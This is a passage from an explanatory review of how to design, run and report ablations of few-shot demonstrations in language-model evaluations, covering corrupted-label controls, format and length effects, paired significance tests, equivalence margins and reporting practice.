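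On GSM8K, eight demonstrations mostly did no better than none once the scoring program was corrected, though some older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained. The original program took the last number in a reply as the answer, which often wasn't the number the model had boxed. The gain that demonstrations showed under that program had come from the form of the answer. Masking more of the demonstrations lowered the scores, and masking everything, including the phrase that introduced the answer, brought them back to the zero-shot baseline.

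Solutions written by stronger models helped a little more than the traditional ones but seldom beat the zero-shot baseline. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" also made little difference, especially to the largest Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations, but their error counts suggest otherwise for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding demonstrations changed which GSM8K problems it solved, even though its total number of errors changed by only one. It got 91 problems wrong both with and without demonstrations, 92 only without them and 91 only with them.

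*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) also traces gains to format. When 16 demonstrations raised accuracy, they did so by teaching the model to reply with a single lowercase word. In another experiment, all 16 demonstrations used the same sentence template, and the test items reversed its spatial logic. Accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%.

The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved similar problems as demonstrations, with high-quality solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All five models did worse with the demonstrations than without them, and more demonstrations did more harm. On AIME, one demonstration lowered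 accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

Sometimes the models copied steps from a problem that only looked the same, and sometimes they missed the useful idea. One demonstration solved its problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. The test problem forbade three chosen chairs in a row, but the model again ruled out pairs. *From Harm to Help* also reports that DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations because of such effects.

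Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found large gains in models of the same type. These are some of their accuracies for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs:

| Model and test | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, MATH | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| R1-32B, MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
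| R1-8B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| R1-32B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

The baselines look unreliable. Given only the question, the 32-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, it averaged 414 interruptions such as "Wait" per problem, and five demonstrations cut this to fewer than three. The demonstrations may mainly have stopped the model from looping without progress. On MATH, a one-sentence instruction produced 91% of the gain from the demonstrations. The instruction did little for this model on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

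Longer prompts can help reasoning models, according to Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. They increased the number of worked examples from 16 to 128 and measured accuracy on the geometry problems in MATH. In the corrupted version, every question kept its own answer, but all of them had the first demonstration's solution:

| Model | Solutions | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
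|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Valid | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Valid | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Corrupted | 67.0 | 70.6 |

The drops at 128 demonstrations are only 1.3 and 2.5 points, though Chung and colleagues take them as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from the solutions. When the solutions were useless, the smaller model still kept 87% of its improvement from 16 to 128 demonstrations, and the larger one kept about half. Changing the order of the demonstrations matters about as much as these drops: two orderings of the same 128 examples gave Qwen3-14B 74.3% and 71.8%. A rise between 16 and 128 demonstrations also doesn't show that either number is better than none.

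OpenAI's GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry, scoring 76.0% with 16 demonstrations and 75.8% with 128, but its score on questions about detective stories rose from 80.5% to 85.7%. Results on other recent models are also mixed. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical fields, two demonstrations helped Gemini 3 Flash on six tasks, hurt it on eight and made no difference on four.

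### An ablation needs a gain to divide

If a model solves 95% of a test whether it is given no demonstrations, valid worked solutions or corrupted ones, there is no few-shot gain to split between valid reasoning and the demonstrations' other features. The equal scores reflect what the model could already do, much as a strong prior can make correct labels redundant. They don't show that the model is insensitive to logical errors or unable to learn from a solution.

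A negative gain is also hard to interpret. If good demonstrations lower accuracy because the model copies from them, the model may score higher with garbled solutions because they give it less to copy. Valid solutions can also lower accuracy for other reasons. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant quantities, such as the weight of some marbles, to the questions in the demonstrations and left the solutions and answers correct. This could lower accuracy on ordinary word problems, especially in smaller models.

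The ablation becomes informative when the model needs something that the demonstrations contain. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compared ten worked solutions to the same kind of science problem with ten solutions to related problems that needed a different formula. The figures are accuracies in five comparisons:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
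| None | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
| Answers only | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Worked, different formula | 77.5 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Worked, same formula | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

Solutions with the right formula raised accuracy by 11 to 43 points. Equally detailed solutions with a different formula left it below the zero-shot baseline in three of the five comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from the particular procedure, not from seeing worked steps in general. The model may have learned only to copy the formula and insert new numbers.

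Worked examples also helped in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), where models estimated a patient's risk from a medical history. The average AUC was 0.648 with five demonstrations that included written reasoning, up from 0.563 with only an instruction to reason. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a general shift towards higher estimates can't explain the rise. The demonstrations also included histories and risk estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the reasoning.

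Even the newest models can gain from plain examples when a task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to navigate artificial graphs whose nodes were named after fruits, and to answer without explanation. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. A control that shuffled the walk through the graph showed that ruling out wrong answers couldn't account for the whole benefit.

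### The model's own reasoning is a separate question

A model that ignores bad logic in its demonstrations may still depend on the logic it writes itself. *From Harm to Help* gives a formula that makes the difference clear. If D stands for the demonstrations, x for the question, z for the model's own reasoning and y for its answer, then

P(y, z | x, D) = P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

Corrupting the demonstrations D can affect both the model's reasoning z and its answer. To find out whether the reasoning causes the answer, a researcher has to keep the question x and D fixed and change z, for example by altering a step in the model's own solution and letting the model continue from there.

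The same study removed D from the second factor by letting models reason with one demonstration in the prompt, then deleting the demonstration before they answered. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed, so some of the harm had come at the answering stage. But accuracy was still below the zero-shot baseline.

Chung and colleagues instead kept the 128 demonstrations and switched off the models' thinking mode, in which they reason before replying. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 65.8%, while its score on the detective stories stayed at 72.7%. Thinking evidently helped with geometry, but the drop doesn't show that the answers followed from the particular steps the model wrote.

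## How should the controls be designed and reported?

A control is useful when rival explanations of a gain predict different scores on it. In a 2026 study of vision-language models, Wang and colleagues designed both the test items and the demonstrations so that rival explanations would predict different scores. They showed a model a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs were visible. The model answered "2", either because it could not count the legs or because its prior that birds have two legs outweighed the image.

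### Images that agree or conflict with the prior

The team used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The correct answer agreed with the model's likely prior in 650 images and conflicted with it in another 510, such as those showing a diamond-shaped stop sign. Demonstrations should help about equally with both kinds of image if they only show how to answer, but mainly with the conflicting ones if they make the model rely on the image.

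Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on the conflicting images and by 2.9 on the agreeing ones. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the changes were +15.1 and −1.6. The 27.2-point figure is uncertain, because the published gains for the five tasks average 22.6 points when weighted by the number of images, but the contrast between the two kinds of image is large with either figure.

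The design rules out several simpler explanations. The zero-shot prompt already stated the answer format and, in four of the five tasks, listed the allowed answers. The demonstrations showed each answer about equally often, so the model could not score higher by copying the most common one. An image generator produced both the agreeing and the conflicting images, so traces of editing did not distinguish them. Two people labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and the team discarded 426 of 936 conflicting candidates because the labels didn't match or the image was poor.

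A ceiling could still have produced the contrast, since the models made fewer mistakes on the agreeing images to begin with. The team therefore calculated the share of zero-shot errors that demonstrations removed:

(accuracy with 16 demonstrations − zero-shot accuracy) / (1 − zero-shot accuracy)

On animal colours, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on conflicting images rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, which removed 89% of its errors. Its accuracy on agreeing images fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, a 46% increase in errors that a ceiling effect can't explain.

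The demonstrations may, however, have taught the models to expect unusual answers, since half of them showed conflicting images where possible. In the counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on conflicting images but lost 6.3 on agreeing ones, as it would if it had become more willing to give unusual leg counts. In the direction task, the correct answer was "up" or "down" for every conflicting image and for none of the agreeing ones. The largest model's 39.8-point gain there could therefore come partly from becoming more willing to say "up" and "down", even though the zero-shot prompt listed both words.

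### What the length-matched prompts contained

An appendix reports controls for the length and content of the prompt. These are the accuracies of the 32-billion-parameter model on the leg-counting task, with 16 demonstrations in every row but the first:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4 |
| Plain shapes, with counts | 43.5 |
| Animals with leg counts, question text removed | 38.9 |
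| Blank images, with leg counts | 28.4 |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6 |
| Traffic signs, with shapes | 25.2 |

The prompt with blank images matches the full prompt in length and layout but scores below the zero-shot baseline, so length and layout alone don't explain the gain. However, it pairs identical blank images with different numbers, and this contradictory evidence may itself lower the score, so the prompt isn't a neutral control.

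Wang and colleagues call the plain-shape demonstrations "unrelated", but these still show the model how to count. Half of the gain remained with these demonstrations, so that half doesn't depend on seeing animals with odd numbers of legs. The colour and traffic-sign demonstrations are less related to the task, and they helped little or did harm. But their answers aren't numbers, so they also suggest the wrong kind of answer. In the version without question text, the team removed the question from both the demonstrations and the test item, so either change could have lowered the score.

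The team shuffled the answers only in a simpler version of the tasks, which used abstract images and had no prior to override. In that version, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers lowered the largest model's accuracy from 81.1% zero-shot to 57.5%, but the smallest model's only from 63.7% to 63.4%. The largest model was evidently sensitive to how answers were paired with images. Without the same test on the conflicting images, we can't tell how much of the 27.2-point gain depended on correct answers.

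Length should have its own control because demonstrations make a prompt much longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested prompts that were five to eight times longer with demonstrations than without. Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random tokens of the same length and measured how far the models' internal activations moved from their zero-shot state. In the published figures, random text moved them 11% to 79% as far as real demonstrations did, and less than half as far in ten of the twelve models. The study did not measure accuracy after random text. Ovcharov also notes that random text differs from demonstrations in vocabulary and grammar as well as meaning, so it controls for more than length.

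Filler text can change accuracy too. *The Illusion of Robustness* put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. GPT-5.5's average score moved by less than a point on each of the four benchmarks, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on a set of science questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on a set of factual ones. An evaluator should therefore compare the filler prompt with the zero-shot baseline as well as with the gold prompt. Small differences in wording can also change results. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how models use past conversations, changing only the heading above the same kind of material moved a measure of memory use by 10 to 14 points.

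### A procedure for an ablation

The evaluator begins with the claim to be tested, such as "the model learned the input-label mapping from the demonstrations", and lists what else could produce the gain. Each rival explanation needs a comparison of its own:

| Rival explanation | Comparison with the gold prompt | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations show the allowed answers and their form | No demonstrations, but an instruction that states both | Test items and scoring |
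| They identify a task the model can already do | Shuffled or random labels | Inputs, order and label frequencies |
| They favour one label through its frequency or position | Balanced labels in several orders | The demonstrations themselves |
| They make the prompt longer | Filler text of the same length | Headings and instructions |
| The model copies the label of a similar example | Similar examples from other classes only | Number of demonstrations |
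| The demonstrations help the model recall the benchmark | New test items, with and without demonstrations | Difficulty and style of the items |

If the claim is that the model learns a new mapping, the evaluator also needs a task the model can't solve from prior knowledge, such as one with abstract labels or something like the cipher test.

The rest of the procedure makes the comparisons fair:

1. Write the zero-shot instruction first, with the label space and answer format in it, and use the same instruction in every condition.
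2. Draw at least ten sets of demonstrations. Use the same sets in the same orders for every labelling condition, so that only the labels differ. Choose the orders without looking at the test scores.
3. Shuffle the gold labels within each set rather than drawing new ones, unless the set is so small that a shuffle often restores the correct labels. In that case, use more demonstrations or report how many labels remained correct.
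4. Repeat the test with different numbers of demonstrations, for example 0, 1, 4, 16 and 32. Format compliance often improves with the first demonstration, as it did in the audio models. A gain that keeps growing with gold labels but not with shuffled ones is better evidence that the model uses the mapping.
5. Run the gold prompt twice with fresh samples, to see how large a difference arises by chance. Add a case with a known effect, such as abstract labels that the model has already shown it can learn. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both kinds of check for a different measurement.
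6. Record separately whether the program could read each reply and whether the reply was correct in any form.
7. Save the result for every item under every condition, with an identifier that links them.

The sixth step can matter more than any change to the labels. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers to a set of maths problems, and the same outputs went from 23.2% to 56.6% correct. Neglecting the seventh step limits the later analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results for 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence tests could compare only three averages per condition.

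### A case with 500 items

Suppose a model scores 74% zero-shot, 80% with gold labels and 78% with random labels on 500 film reviews. The few-shot gain is 6 points, and random labels remove 2 of them. The effect ratio from the 2022 debate would be 2/6, as if correct labels accounted for a third of the gain.

The results for single items show how uncertain that third is:

| | Right with random labels | Wrong with random labels |
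|---|---|---|
| Right with gold labels | 365 | 35 |
| Wrong with gold labels | 25 | 75 |

The difference between the two conditions comes from the 60 items whose results changed, which split 35 to 25. The other 440 had the same result in both conditions, so they give no evidence about which prompt is better. By McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four if each of the 60 items were equally likely to go either way.

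An interval is more informative than the test alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the differences between the two scores on each item. Let dᵢ be 1 if item i is right only with gold labels, −1 if it is right only with random labels, and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average difference and n as the number of items, the standard error is

SE = √( sum of (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

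Here d̄ is 10/500 = 0.02 and SE is about 0.0155. The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE, or about −1 to 5 points, so correct labels could account for anywhere from none to most of the 6-point gain. The gain is also uncertain, which makes the ratio even less certain. If 50 items were right only with gold demonstrations and 20 only with no demonstrations, the gain's interval would be about 3 to 9 points.

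With only the two percentages, an evaluator would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of items, which would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of about −3 to 7. Pairing narrows the interval because an item that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other, and subtracting the paired scores removes that shared difficulty.

Related items need another correction. If the 500 reviews were 100 reviews in five languages each, they would provide much less independent evidence than 500 unrelated reviews. Miller's formula for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Repeated answers to the same item are not independent either, so an evaluator who collects ten replies to each of 500 items should average the replies for each item before calculating the interval, rather than count them as 5,000 independent results.

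### How small a difference counts as none?

Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, so a non-significant McNemar's test does not show that the labels had no effect. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the researcher has to choose the smallest effect that would matter (the equivalence margin, m) before seeing the results, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

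The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above −m and the other whether it is below m, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −m and m. In the film-review case, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points.

The margin should be chosen relative to the few-shot gain, which is 6 points here. An evaluator who would call the labels unimportant if they contributed less than a third of that gain needs a margin of 2 points. The interval includes zero but extends beyond 2, so the evaluator can't conclude either that the labels have an effect or that they are unimportant. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator could declare the two prompts equivalent, but that margin would treat an effect of almost 5 points as negligible even though it would be most of the gain.

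A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of its puzzles with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically significant differences of at most 4.8 points, and the study counted the two versions as equivalent for them. That margin suited a benchmark with broad bands of difficulty, but it would be too wide to help divide a 6-point gain among its possible causes.

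If nobody set a margin in advance, the evaluator can still report the smallest margin the data would satisfy, here about 4.5 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its null results this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a figure only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence, because the margin came from the data.

The number of items needed depends on how often the two prompts give different results. Call that share p, which is 60/500 = 0.12 here. Singh's planning formula, for a true difference of zero and an intended 80% chance of success, is

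n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

For a margin of 2 points, this gives 1,855 items. But each of the two tests then has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. Lakens's version allows for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number to 2,570 items. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many. With 500 items, the evaluator could expect to confirm only a margin of about 4.5 points.

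### Different examples can give a different answer

The interval of −1 to 5 accounts for the choice of test items but not for the choice of demonstrations, because it is based on only one gold prompt and one random-label prompt. Using another 16 reviews as demonstrations, or the same ones in another order, might give a different result.

Suppose the evaluator repeats the comparison with five sets of demonstrations and the same 500 items, and the differences between gold and random labels are 2, −3, 6, 1 and 4 points. The average is again 2. The standard deviation between sets is 3.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.4/√5 = 1.5. With only five sets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about −2 to 6. More test items would barely narrow it if the differences vary mainly because of the demonstrations.

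In the vision-language study, the 32-billion-parameter model's leg-counting accuracy averaged 53.7% over ten sets of 16 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. In the control table, the scores for animal and plain-shape demonstrations differ by 10.9 points, which is less than that standard deviation, and the table gives no standard deviations for them. A comparison using a single set of each kind could easily have reversed their order.

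Scores vary more when the model's answers are sampled with some randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from that due to the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison could only detect differences between two models of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, is a poor substitute for averaging. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variation from the answers to the questions.

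The evaluator can account for all these sources of variation together by resampling whole items and whole sets of demonstrations many times and recalculating the difference each time. A statistical model can also account for them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats the language models as fixed and the questions as a random sample. For an ablation, the prompt conditions would replace the language models, and the sets of demonstrations would be a second random sample.

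### What to report

Recent guidance recommends reporting more than a score per condition. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance or released the item results for the tasks in question. Singh's proposed standard, which also suits ablations well, is to declare the margin, run the paired test against it, report how many items changed in each direction, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the results for each item.

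The number of items that change from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, matters because the two kinds of change can cancel out and leave accuracy the same. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

Several controls also mean several chances of a false alarm. Seven prompt conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so the evaluator should name the few that test the claim and correct for their number. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas's software reports each comparison as a difference with its interval, p-value and number of items. For the film reviews, such a report might read:

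> Accuracy was 2.0 points higher with gold labels than with random labels (95% interval −1.0 to 5.0, exact McNemar p = 0.25, n = 500). The model answered 35 items correctly only with gold labels and 25 only with random labels. Against the 2-point margin set in advance, the result is undetermined. The test used one set of demonstrations.

The full report would add the zero-shot, gold and random scores, the share of readable replies, the exact prompts and the extraction code. It would also give the log-likelihood where the service provides probabilities.

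### Reading the pattern of results

Equal scores with matching and mismatched examples need careful interpretation. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) tested versions of a robot-control model with both kinds of example, and one version succeeded in the same 4 of 40 attempts with either kind. According to the study, that version could be ignoring its examples or could be unable to do the task. The study also withdrew six other interpretations that had looked well supported, because repeated measurements overturned them.

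In the table below, "higher" and "lower" mean that the interval excludes zero, and "equivalent" means that the 90% interval lies within a margin set in advance.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gold higher than zero-shot; random equivalent to gold | Accuracy on this task depends little on correct labels | Whether the model can use the mapping when its prior doesn't help |
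| Gold higher than random; random higher than zero-shot | Correct labels help, and so does something else in the demonstrations | The exact shares, because random labels can also mislead |
| Random lower than zero-shot | The random-label prompt does harm | How much the gold prompt taught |
| Gold and random neither different nor equivalent | Nothing about the labels | Everything, until there are more items or more sets of demonstrations |
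| Gold equivalent to zero-shot, both near 100% | The model didn't need the demonstrations | Whether it could learn from them |
| Gold and corrupted prompts both near chance | Nothing about what the model uses | Whether it ignores the demonstrations or can't do the task |
| Gold equivalent to a zero-shot prompt that states the labels and format | An instruction can replace the demonstrations | Whether they work in the same way |
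| More readable replies, but no more correct ones when the scorer accepts any form | The gain in the strict score is format compliance | Whether the demonstrations teach anything on harder items |
| Filler text equivalent to gold, both higher than zero-shot | The gain doesn't require the content of the demonstrations | Whether length or some other property of the filler is responsible |
| Abstract labels above chance when consistent, at chance when shuffled | The model learned from the pairs which symbol goes with which class | Whether it already knew the classes |
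| Flipped labels below chance on a balanced two-label test | The model followed the reversed rule at least partly | Whether it would do so with fewer demonstrations or a stronger prior |
| Gain mainly on items that conflict with the prior | Format alone doesn't explain the gain | Whether the model relies on the input or has come to expect unusual answers |
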